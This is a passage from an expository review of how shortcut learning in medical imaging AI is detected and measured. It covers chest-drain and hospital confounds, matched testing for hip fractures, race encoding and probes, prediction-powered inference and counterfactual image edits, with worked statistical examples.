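Very strong shortcuts show up with even fewer cases. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained networks on CheXpert images in which drains and collapsed lungs usually occurred together, then tested them on 100 images, 25 for each combination of drain and disease. On the 50 images that showed only a drain or only a collapsed lung, a standard network had an AUC of 0.23. The usual formula for the sampling error of an AUC gives a 95% interval of about 0.10 to 0.36, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Their reported spread of 0.017 is much smaller because it measures variation between ten training runs, not between patients.

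Targeted sampling works only if someone already suspects that the drain is a shortcut. Random sampling needs 200 times as many labels, but researchers can reuse those labels to test other cues.

Examining a model's errors can raise suspicion of a shortcut with fewer labelled cases. In the example, patients without a drain are a quarter of the diseased but half of the misses, because the model misses 30% of them and 10% of those with a drain. About 133 diseased patients would produce 20 misses. About ten of those would lack a drain, and a radiologist could well notice that. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the drain problem through such an audit, but they warn that an auditor may overlook a rare subgroup or a pattern that is hard to see.

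### Wrong reference labels

The 124-case design also assumes that the known positives are correctly labelled. In ChestX-ray14, the pneumothorax label was right for about 90% of the images with a drain and 60% of those without. An expert would have to check about 103 drain-free images with the label to find 62 real cases.

Unchecked label errors can look like a shortcut. Suppose a model detects collapsed lungs perfectly and ignores drains, and the images wrongly labelled as collapsed lungs look like ordinary images without one. The model ranks every genuine case above every healthy one, but it ranks a wrongly labelled case above a healthy one only half the time. Its measured AUC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 for patients with a drain, and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80 for patients without. These figures are close to the 0.94 and 0.77 that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured, so their comparison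 can't show how much of the gap came from the network's use of drains and how much from label errors.

Kina and Petersen's result is harder to explain this way. Random label errors pull an AUC towards 0.5. A perfect model would score as low as 0.23 only if collapsed lungs were far more common among the "healthy" patients with drains than among the "diseased" patients without them. The drain labels were imperfect too, as a second network supplied them for most of the CheXpert images. That network had an AUC of 0.84 on a 60-image test, and Kina and Petersen kept only its most confident predictions.

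The direct remedy for faulty labels is a better reference standard, because more cases with the same faulty labels would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeats its main test on a collection in which a radiologist outlined each collapsed lung, because labels taken from reports make the measured sensitivity hard to interpret.

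### How often papers report their uncertainty

Few papers report enough for readers to judge such limits. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) reviewed all 221 papers on segmentation (outlining an organ or lesion) from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing. More than half reported no measure of variability, and only one reported confidence intervals.

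For 77 of the papers, they reconstructed the missing intervals by using the average score to estimate how much scores varied between images. The score was the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between two outlines from 0 to 1. The median interval was 0.03 wide, while the median lead of the best method over the runner-up was 0.01. In 64.9% of the papers, the runner-up's average fell inside the winner's interval. This doesn't settle which method is better, because two methods tested on the same images tend to score low on the same ones, and that shared variation cancels out when their scores are compared image by image.

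*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this overlap. For classification, only images that exactly one of the two models gets right can help show which model is more accurate, much as only conflicting cases can separate two rules. Suppose two models score 80% and 79% on 500 images and are both right on 67% of them. Then only the first is right on 65 images, and only the second is right on 60. Under the paper's formula, which starts with no preference for either model, the second has about a one-in-three chance of being at least as good as the first.

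Christodoulou and colleagues applied the formula to 43 classification and 131 segmentation papers from the same conference. The chance that the runner-up was at least as good exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and exceeded 30% in 58% of them. For the segmentation papers, the corresponding figures were 53% and 25%. A claim in any of these papers can still be true. Papers rarely report how often two models are right together, so the team borrowed a typical value from other datasets, though their conclusions held when they varied it.

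The median classification test set had 500 images, and they calculate that detecting a one-point gain in accuracy takes at least eight times as many. At 1% prevalence, a random set of 500 would contain about five patients with a collapsed lung, and the subgroup without a drain would number one or two. With 39 pneumonia cases, Zech and colleagues' external test gave an AUC interval of 0.745 to 0.885.

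### Ways to save labels

*Stratified sampling* divides the images into groups, or strata, and draws a chosen number at random from each. The 124-case design is an example. Because the sample no longer has the hospital's mix of patients, an overall figure must weight each group's result by how common that group is at the hospital. If sensitivity is 90% with a drain and 70% without, and a quarter of the diseased patients lack a drain, overall sensitivity is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 70% = 85%, whereas a plain average over the 124 cases would give 80%. Stratified sampling fails when nobody has recorded the cue, and wrong weights make the overall figure wrong.

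*Active testing* chooses individual images to label, without named strata. *Active Testing* (2021) introduced the framework, in which researchers start with a fixed model and a pool of unlabelled images. They give each image a probability of selection, draw one, get its label, and repeat. The ideal rule, given in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025), is to make each image's probability of selection proportional to the model's expected error on it.

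The estimated error rate must be corrected for this selection. Suppose a pool has 100 suspicious images with a 20% error rate and 900 ordinary ones with a 2% error rate, so the true overall rate is 3.8%. If an expert labels 50 of each, they will find 10 and 1 errors on average, an unweighted rate of 11%. But each suspicious label represents 2 images in the pool and each ordinary label represents 18, so the weighted total is 10 × 2 + 1 × 18 = 38 errors per 1,000 images, or 3.8%. If the selection probabilities change after each label, the weights must also account for the order of selection, as they do in the LURE estimator by Farquhar and colleagues.

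The selection rule relies on researchers guessing where the model will be wrong, and a shortcut can make that guess fail. Researchers often base the guess on the model's own uncertainty. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses twice the smaller of p and 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability. If the model under test supplies p, an image with p = 0.5 scores 1. Suppose that model detects drains rather than collapsed lungs, and gives p = 0.01 to a collapsed lung without a drain. That image scores 0.02, so the expert is fifty times less likely to see it. If the expert does see it, the error carries a very large weight. The estimate is still *unbiased*, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, but any single estimate may be far off.

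Wu and colleagues limit this problem by mixing in some uniform sampling, so that every image has a chance of being selected. Their method can pick any remaining image at each step and update its predictions after each label. Across eight datasets, it usually beat an earlier method that had to accept or skip images in a fixed order, but comparisons with simpler methods, including uniform sampling, showed that the extra adaptation sometimes made estimates less precise. These methods also aim to estimate an overall average, and they can do that precisely while labelling hardly any images from drain-free patients.

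### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* uses a model to label a large set of images and a few expert labels to correct the result. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this estimate for a mean:

estimate = (average prediction on N unlabelled images) − (average of prediction minus expert label on n labelled images).

Suppose a hospital wants to know what share of its X-rays show a collapsed lung. A model flags 12% of 10,000 unlabelled images. On 200 others, it flags 26 and an expert finds 18 positive, with ten false alarms and two misses. The model's average error is therefore 8/200, or 4 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 12% − 4% = 8%. The 95% interval is

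estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the errors / n + variance of the predictions / N).

The errors are +1 for a false alarm, −1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, so their variance is 12/200 − 0.04² = 0.058. The variance of the predictions is 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.106. The interval is 8% ± 3.4 points, compared with 9% ± 4.0 points from the 200 expert labels alone.

*PPI++* (2023) improves on this by multiplying the predictions by a weight λ in both parts of the formula. With λ = 0 the method uses only the expert labels, and with λ = 1 it matches the original version. In the example the best λ is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 8.4% ± 2.8 points. Experts would have to label about twice as many images to get that precision without the model.

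Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, provide a rule of thumb for the saving. When unlabelled images are plentiful, the share of expert labels saved is about R², the squared correlation between predictions and true labels. They planned three studies with real data:

| What the study estimates | Expert labels without predictions | With the best model | R² |
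|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in the shares of two pancreatic cell types | 785 | 306 | 0.98 |
| Average blood pressure | 187 | 142 | 0.26 |
| Share of skin images with melanoma | 1,334 | 1,296 | below 0.05 |

The cell study saved fewer labels than expected from its R² because it had only 500 unlabelled cells. The melanoma model had an AUC of 0.83, but only 1.8% of the images showed melanoma. When a disease is that rare, even a model that ranks patients fairly well can have a low correlation with the true labels. Many shortcut tests involve cases that are at least as rare.

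The method can also estimate how often a model is wrong among patients without drains, if a second model is used to predict the correct answers. But if the second model also relies on drains, it will give nearly the same answer for all these patients. Its predictions will then have almost no correlation with the correct answers in that group, and the method will no longer reduce the number of labelled cases needed.

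The guarantee also requires the expert labels to come from the same population as the unlabelled images, which is not true if, for instance, only patients flagged by the model get a follow-up test. The labels must be correct too, because the method moves the estimate towards whatever the experts said. The intervals rely on a normal approximation, which is least reliable with fewer than about 25 expert labels.

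The basic formula assumes that nobody trained the predictor on the labels that correct it. In a simulation with 200 labels, *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that breaking this rule reduced the coverage of 95% intervals to 87.1%. For researchers who have no other labels, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) proposes splitting the labelled cases into parts and correcting the predictions for each part with a model trained on the others. In the 2026 simulation, a similar split restored coverage to 94.0%. With a poor predictor and no tuned weight, the same simulation produced wider intervals (1.22) than the expert labels alone (1.15).

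*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines this correction with active selection. The method needed substantially fewer labels to produce reliable intervals on tabular and image tasks. The quantity estimated is again a model's average error.

### Searching many subgroups

Researchers who don't suspect a particular cue can compare performance across every recorded attribute, but each comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

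The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 20 tests, the threshold becomes 0.25% and the factor 1.96 in the sample-size formula rises to 3.02. Telling 90% sensitivity from 70% then takes 118 cases per group instead of 62. A less strict alternative limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. André and colleagues used it for the 3,078 tests in their study. Neither correction helps much with combinations of attributes, because ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 subgroups, more than the number of images in a typical test set.

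Such a search is also limited to what the hospital recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) criticises the standard practice of splitting test data by recorded categories on these grounds, since records may not capture differences in the image signal itself. Alternatively, software can group images by their internal representation in the network and look for groups with many errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this on the collapsed-lung images. Drains were present in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group, so an expert comparing the groups would have had a strong hint of the shortcut. On a collection of bone and joint X-rays, the same procedure did not separate the subgroups they already knew about.

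Software that picks out groups because their error rates differ will tend to exaggerate the difference if it is measured in the same data. Researchers therefore need to test the suspected cue separately, and *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) describes one such test. An automated search had pointed to chest drains, which were not equally common in men and women. In CheXpert, a model's performance on collapsed lung differed significantly between the sexes (p < 0.001), but not after the researchers balanced the test data by drain (p > 0.1). The second result doesn't prove that the gap closed completely, since the test could have missed a smaller gap.

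If researchers search for a shortcut in one set of patients and confirm it in another, only the second set needs the better labels. They can search thousands of images using labels from reports, choose one suspected cue, and then have experts check new cases. Because the confirmation tests a single cue chosen in advance, the ordinary 5% significance threshold applies, and 62 verified cases per group are enough to distinguish a rate of 90% from one of 70%.

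## Comparisons across hospitals and patient groups

A model that has learned to rely on one hospital's metal marker can't use that clue at a hospital without the marker. Researchers can therefore sometimes expose a shortcut by testing the model at another hospital, even if they don't suspect any particular cue. Zech and colleagues did this for pneumonia with 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems.

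| Hospital system | X-rays | Patients | Labelled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 112,120 | 30,805 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 12,904 | 34.2% |
| Indiana | 3,807 | 3,683 | 1.0% |

Researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and measured the AUC of each on images not used to train it.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
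|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospital systems had an internal AUC of 0.931 and an external AUC of 0.815. The external AUC is based on only 39 pneumonia cases, but even the upper end of its 95% interval (0.885) is below the internal AUC. Within each system, this network did about as well as the network trained on that system alone. Its AUC on the pooled data was much higher than its AUC on either system separately.

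### Why the hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.86

The pooled test set had 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH. At each hospital's overall pneumonia rate, about 2,870 of the Mount Sinai images and 266 of the NIH images would be positive for pneumonia. Mount Sinai would then supply 91.5% of the positive images but only 20.2% of the negative ones.

A rule could ignore the lungs and score every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Its AUC is based on four kinds of diseased-healthy pairs, depending on which hospital system each image comes from, and pairs from the same system count as ties.

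| Diseased case from | Healthy case from | Share of all pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 0.915 × 0.798 = 0.730 | 1 |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 0.915 × 0.202 = 0.185 | ½ |
| NIH | NIH | 0.085 × 0.798 = 0.068 | ½ |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 0.085 × 0.202 = 0.017 | 0 |

The calculated AUC is 0.730 + ½ × (0.185 + 0.068), or about 0.857, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861. Their accuracy figures imply that pneumonia was slightly more common in the Mount Sinai test images (about 36%) than in the full collection, which explains the difference.

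The same table explains the AUC of 0.931. Suppose a model scores every Mount Sinai image higher than every NIH image, and ranks the images within each system as accurately as the jointly trained network did. Its AUC would be 0.730 + 0.185 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733 = 0.929. A network could therefore get almost exactly the measured result by recognising the hospital system and reading lungs moderately well. The network trained only on NIH images could not learn how the two systems differed, and it scored 0.773 on the same pooled test.

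The inflated AUC would mislead a doctor at any single hospital about false alarms. Zech and colleagues set the alarm threshold separately for each test set so that the network caught at least 95% of the pneumonia cases. The network then cleared 70.6% of the healthy cases in the pooled images, but only 45.1% at Mount Sinai, 23.4% at the NIH and 23.0% at Indiana.

### Changing only the prevalence

The drop at Indiana doesn't by itself prove that the network relied on the hospital, because the patients differed too. All the Indiana images came from outpatients, while most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. Zech and colleagues therefore built five artificial training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between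 the two hospital systems changed. The table's column for the hospital alone shows the result of the pair calculation above for each set.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC of hospital alone | Network, internal test | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
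| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital carried no information about the disease, internal and external performance were nearly the same. Any imbalance, in either direction, raised the internal score but not the score at Indiana. This is stronger evidence than the original comparison because the researchers controlled the correlation. Whether the shortcut made the networks worse at Indiana is less certain, because the interval for the lowest result there (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps the one for the balanced network (0.645 to 0.819), again because there were only 39 cases.

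### How a network recognises a hospital

A network can exploit a difference between hospitals only if the images reveal where they came from. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the source, and it was right for 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images and, with much less training data, for 737 of 771 from Indiana. They also divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each and found that, on average, 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. Cropping out the metal token would therefore not have hidden the hospital. Zech and colleagues suggest that differences in image processing or file compression could also have revealed it.

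Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. A second network correctly identified the department for all 6,254 portable Mount Sinai scans in its test set. The researchers later noticed that the emergency department's scans had black and white reversed. Those scans also carried distinctive text.

Testing whether a network can identify the hospital or department from an image doesn't require a radiologist, because the labels are the names of hospitals and departments. But the test only establishes that the cue is available, because a different network diagnoses pneumonia and may not use it.

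### Hip fractures after matching

Researchers can test whether a diagnostic model depends on such cues by choosing test patients among whom the cues do not predict the disease. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues did this in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), using 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of which showed a fracture.

The researchers first found that they could use the images to predict all 19 of the other facts they tested. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer and 0.79 for whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority, but only 0.78 for fracture. A model given only facts about the hospital's process, such as the scanner, the department and the priority of the order, predicted fractures better, with an AUC of 0.89.

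The test set contained 207 images with a fracture. The researchers matched each one to a fracture-free image from a patient with similar records, then repeated the matching using more variables each time.

| How they chose the fracture-free images | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched also on body mass index, pain and a recent fall | 0.67 |
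| Matched also on hospital process variables | 0.52 |

With full matching, the model performed no better than chance (95% interval 0.46 to 0.58). It had been predicting fractures from the kind of patient and visit. Matching on age and sex alone, the more common precaution, would not have revealed this.

The result is extreme partly because of how Badgeley and colleagues built the model. They took a network trained on everyday photographs, reduced its description of each X-ray to ten numbers, and trained a simple classifier on those. The model of scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten numbers, so the classifier received a lot of information about the scanner and perhaps little about the bone. The training set also had only 572 images with a fracture, and Badgeley and colleagues suggest that this shortage may have led the classifier to rely more on the correlated variables.

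Results from a second model support this reading. William Gale and colleagues trained a hip fracture network in Adelaide on about twice as many images, 12% of which showed fractures. Their pipeline first cropped each image to the hip joint and kept it at high resolution. When Badgeley and colleagues applied the matching test to this network, its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. The test was less strict because the Adelaide records offered fewer variables to match on, but the result shows that a network can learn to detect the fracture itself.

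Badgeley and colleagues also simulated a doctor who combines the Mount Sinai model's score with what the doctor already knows about the patient. If the simulated doctor treated the score as independent evidence, the combined AUC was 0.84. A model trained on the image and the patient data together reached 0.86, because it could allow for the overlap between them. The loss is small, but it comes from counting the same facts twice, and a doctor who doesn't know what information the score is based on can't correct for it.

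### Hidden subgroups

The Adelaide network passed the matching test, but its high average hid a weakness on subtle fractures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that it caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. No spurious cue was involved. They call the general problem *hidden stratification*. It occurs when one label covers several kinds of case that nobody has labelled separately, and the common kinds dominate the average. In the collapsed-lung example, the subgroups also differed by a cue, the chest drain.

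They describe three ways to find such subgroups. In *schema completion*, an expert lists the important subgroups in advance and labels the test set accordingly, which is how they found the weakness on subtle fractures. The results are easy to interpret and a professional body could standardise the list, but the method can't reveal a subgroup the expert didn't think of. A new treatment can also make the list out of date. In *error auditing*, which led them to the drains, an expert searches through a model's mistakes. This takes less work because the expert labels only the subgroups that look suspicious.

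The third method, *algorithmic measurement*, groups images automatically. It separated the drains but failed on bone and joint X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* objects that training teaches a network to ignore variation that doesn't help with its task, so its internal features may no longer contain the difference that defines a subgroup. This objection is weaker for shortcuts, because a network can't rely on a cue that its features have lost, which may be why the method worked for drains.

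An expert still has to identify what the images in a high-error group have in common. Methods that train a model to do better on its worst group usually need the groups to be defined in advance. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) tries to address this limitation for hospitals with incomplete records.

### Why another hospital may not expose the drain

Testing the collapsed-lung model at a second hospital might not have revealed its weakness. Suppose two hospitals each put drains in 80% of their patients with a collapsed lung, and 2% of their other patients have drains for other reasons. A model that detects only drains has an AUC of (1 + 0.80 − 0.02)/2 = 0.89 at both, so the generalization gap is zero, and testing at more hospitals with the same practice would leave it at zero. Among untreated emergency patients, who have no drains, the same model has an AUC of 0.5.

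Using the metal token was a local habit, but drains are standard treatment. Zech and colleagues point out that portable scanners could be a similar cue for pneumonia, since hospitals use them for patients too ill to move. To expose such a cue, researchers have to compare patients at different stages of care, such as before and after treatment. They therefore need to know something about how the disease is treated, and they also need data from other hospitals.

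A generalization gap can also appear without a shortcut. The network trained only at Mount Sinai fell from 0.802 there to 0.717 at the NIH, but the two systems also used different labelling rules and treated different patients. Zech and colleagues note that external performance can also be better than internal, for instance if the external test set contains only clear examples that a doctor selected and labelled by hand.

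### Predicting what an image should not reveal

Researchers can also test how much stray information a dataset contains by training a network to predict something with no plausible connection to the image. Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling did this with knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research collection. Their networks predicted whether patients abstained from beer or refried beans, according to *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, a statement from Dartmouth Health, the hospital group where Hill and Schilling work. ZME Science reports accuracies of 73% for beer and 63% for beans and describes the results as statistically significant, but it doesn't give the number of patients who abstained, so these figures don't show how much better the networks did than guessing.

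The likely explanation is that the networks recognised where and how each X-ray was taken. The X-rays came from several clinical sites, and a network could identify the site with 98.2% accuracy. If people at one site drink less beer, recognising the site helps to predict who abstains. The networks could also predict the year an X-ray was taken. The researchers tried to remove such cues, but Dartmouth Health reports only marginal success, because the networks then used other patterns they had not relied on before.

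A test like this needs no expert labels, because the answers come from questionnaires and records. It is most useful as a warning about the dataset. If a network can predict beer drinking from these knee images, then similar accuracy in predicting a new disease marker doesn't establish that the marker is in the knee.

Race is a harder case because nobody knows in advance what could be learned about it from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, 0.80 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and up to 0.81 on mammograms. Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from such images.

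Gichoya and colleagues tested possible explanations by measuring how well each factor predicted race without the image. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the disease labels gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build combined gave 0.65, compared with more than 0.95 for the images. Removing the brightest pixels, which include most of the bone, barely changed the result. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole. They still performed well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays.

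Some of the racial signal in X-rays may come from how hospitals take the images. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness in CXR Diagnosis* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites work by William Lotter which found that technical settings such as the direction of the X-ray beam contribute substantially to race prediction. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, models given heart ultrasound videos predicted age and sex accurately across institutions, but they predicted race less accurately and those predictions didn't transfer well. The experiments suggested that the models were predicting race through other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large patient populations. Race prediction evidently doesn't work equally well for every kind of image. This doesn't refute the X-ray result, since ultrasound videos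 and X-rays may contain different information.

### Information that is present but not used

Gichoya and colleagues write that their work "did not establish new disparities" in performance by race. They still conclude, based on their results and gaps reported by others, that models appear to use their ability to recognise race and so produce different outcomes for different groups, a claim that needs a different kind of evidence.

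Gichoya and colleagues had also tested networks trained to detect disease. They froze such a network and replaced its last layer with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity to test what information it holds. They trained the probe to predict race, and it succeeded. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports similar results for age, race and sex in models for chest X-rays, eye images and skin photographs.

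Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) explain in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* why a successful probe for race doesn't show that a model uses race in its diagnosis. The body of a network turns an image into a list of features, and the last layer weights and adds them to produce the diagnosis. A probe replaces that last layer with a new one, so it tests what the features could be used for. For example, a network might describe each image with two independent, normally distributed numbers of equal spread, x₁ and x₂. If the disease score depends only on x₁ + x₂ and race only on x₁ − x₂, a probe can recover race perfectly by subtracting, but the disease score contains no information about race because the sum and the difference are independent.

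Sutariya and Petersen report that when Glocker and colleagues probed models trained to detect a disease, they found about as much racial information as in a network trained only on everyday photographs, which could not have learned a link between race and disease. If the disease models had learned to rely on race, we would expect their features to contain more. In Sutariya and Petersen's own experiment, a probe on a disease network predicted race with an AUC of 0.64, far below the figures that Gichoya and colleagues obtained by training whole networks to predict race. The two studies used different racial categories and test sets, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a network trained for diagnosis doesn't seem to pick up most of the racial information in an X-ray.

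To test directly whether a model uses information about a patient attribute, researchers have to change the amount of that information and see whether the output changes. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* measures whether models that encode an attribute more strongly also treat patient groups less equally. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the information instead. They took the features that six image networks produced for 230,697 X-rays, subtracted the part that a linear formula could predict from a patient attribute, trained a new disease classifier on the remainder and recorded the drop in AUC. They repeated this for 24 attributes and ten findings. Four of the networks had been trained on everyday images, one on biomedical images and one on chest X-rays.

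| Attribute | How well a probe predicts it (AUC) | Average drop in AUC for the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Performance dropped most when classifiers lost information about heart failure and almost not at all when they lost information about sex, even though sex was the easiest attribute to detect. The strength of the association between an attribute and a finding among the patients explained about half of the variation in these drops, while the choice of network explained no detectable variation. A large drop doesn't prove that a classifier relied on a shortcut. Heart failure causes fluid in the lungs and is associated with an enlarged heart, so a classifier that loses information about it may be losing genuine signs of disease.

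The method removes only information that can be extracted with a linear formula. A more flexible probe could still predict sex from the remaining features with an AUC of 0.97 and race with 0.91. In a further check on five attributes, Kim and colleagues removed information with a non-linear method and got the same ranking. Race and sex still had the smallest effects, though these were not quite zero. The experiment also covers only simple classifiers on top of fixed features. There is more opportunity for a shortcut to develop when every layer of a network is trained on the diagnosis.

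### Differences between patient groups

Some of the concern about race began with differences in error rates. Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that chest X-ray models more often misclassified ill patients as healthy when they were female, young, Black, Hispanic or insured through Medicaid, the American programme for people on low incomes. Such differences matter to patients whatever their cause, but they are weak evidence about what information the model uses. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) similarly cautions that, for tissue slides, neither a gap in performance nor the ability to predict race establishes that a clinical model relies on race.

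Error rates can differ between patient groups partly because the groups also differ in age and disease rate. In the data that Glocker and colleagues used, Black patients in CheXpert were on average five to eight years younger than the other groups. In MIMIC-CXR, the label "no finding" applied to 38% of images from Black patients and 29% of those from White patients. Glocker and colleagues redrew the test sets so that the groups had similar ages and disease rates, which removed part of the difference in error rates. The original difference can still cause harm, because the patients a hospital treats are not rebalanced in this way.

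Whether a model performs equally well in two groups also depends on the measure. Suppose a model gives two healthy patients in one group scores of 0.1 and 0.3, and two diseased patients 0.4 and 0.7. In a second group, every score is 0.2 higher. The AUC is 1 in both groups because, within each group, every diseased patient scores higher than every healthy one. But if the model raises an alarm at scores of 0.5 or above, it misses one of the two diseased patients in the first group and raises a false alarm for one of the two healthy patients in the second.

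In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models and found race differences in false alarm rates that an audit comparing only AUCs would have missed. Two hospitals had recorded patients' race, and no model had a statistically significant race difference in AUC at either. At one hospital, however, 107 models had significantly different false alarm rates, with a median difference of 12 per 100 images without the finding. At the other, 54 models did, with a median of 6.

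Scores would shift between groups if a model added each group's disease rate to its reading of the image, much as the pneumonia network did with hospitals. The shift could also have other causes, such as differences between groups in how ill the patients labelled healthy really are. The pattern also appeared in classifiers built on a network with random, untrained weights, so it doesn't depend on anything the image network learned in training.

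The same distinction may explain an apparent conflict between two studies that removed demographic information. When Kim and colleagues removed the linear traces of age, heart failure and an irregular heartbeat together, the gaps in AUC between age groups didn't shrink. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, removed the linear traces of age, sex and race from similar features and did reduce the age gaps, but they measured how often the model classified ill patients as healthy at a fixed threshold. That rate can change while the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUC, stays the same.

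Pooling hospitals can distort these comparisons in the same way it inflated the pneumonia AUC. In Lotfinia and colleagues' data, all 552 Hispanic test patients came from one hospital and 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients came from the other. Comparing the two groups across the pooled data would largely mean comparing the two hospitals. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore tested each hospital separately, then repeated the tests within age bands and within images taken from the same direction.

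Correcting for a variable requires a record of it. Badgeley and colleagues could detect the shortcuts in their fracture model only because Mount Sinai had recorded details of the scanner, department and order. They noted in 2019 that the largest public X-ray collections lacked these details. Researchers without them can't match patients on those variables, but they can alter the image and see whether the model's output changes, as others later did with COVID-19 models.

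## Editing images to see what a model responds to

Two photographs of the same mole, one with surgical ink on the skin and one without, have the same correct diagnosis. If a model scores them differently, the ink is probably the reason. Researchers can make this comparison without matching patients or knowing which scanner the hospital used. They call an image edited to add or remove a feature such as ink a *counterfactual image*.

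Winkler and colleagues used this design in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) to test a melanoma network already approved in Europe as a medical device. They photographed 130 lesions with and without marks from a violet surgical pen, then cropped the ink out of the marked images by hand. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they reported.

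| Photographs | Melanomas flagged | Benign moles flagged | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 | 97.2% | 0.993 |

Ink more than tripled the false alarms but had less effect on the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks the lesions. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was common in the melanoma images used for training.

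The cropped photographs produced fewer false alarms than the ones that never had ink, a difference the ink can't explain. Cropping was meant to remove the ink, but it also removed the surrounding skin and made the lesion fill more of the picture. Either change could have reduced the false alarms.

Measuring how much the ink changes a model's score doesn't require a diagnosis. Winkler and colleagues needed the diagnoses only to count false alarms. Where correct labels are scarce, this method has a large advantage over comparing error rates, but someone has to think of testing the ink first.

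### COVID-19 images pooled from separate sources

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers trying to detect the disease on chest X-rays had very few positive images. Several teams took theirs from a public collection of pictures from journal articles and websites. For images of patients without COVID-19, they used the NIH's ChestX-ray14 collection or a dataset derived from it. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) rebuilt a dataset of this kind to see what networks learned from it. DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), describes the experiments in full.

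The rebuilt dataset combined 408 images from publications and websites with 112,120 from the NIH. The thesis lists 312 of the 408 as COVID-19 and all the NIH images as negative. Even if the other 96 counted as negatives, a rule that flagged every image from publications and websites would have an AUC above 0.999. Image source and diagnosis were therefore almost completely confounded because of how researchers had made up for a shortage of positive cases.

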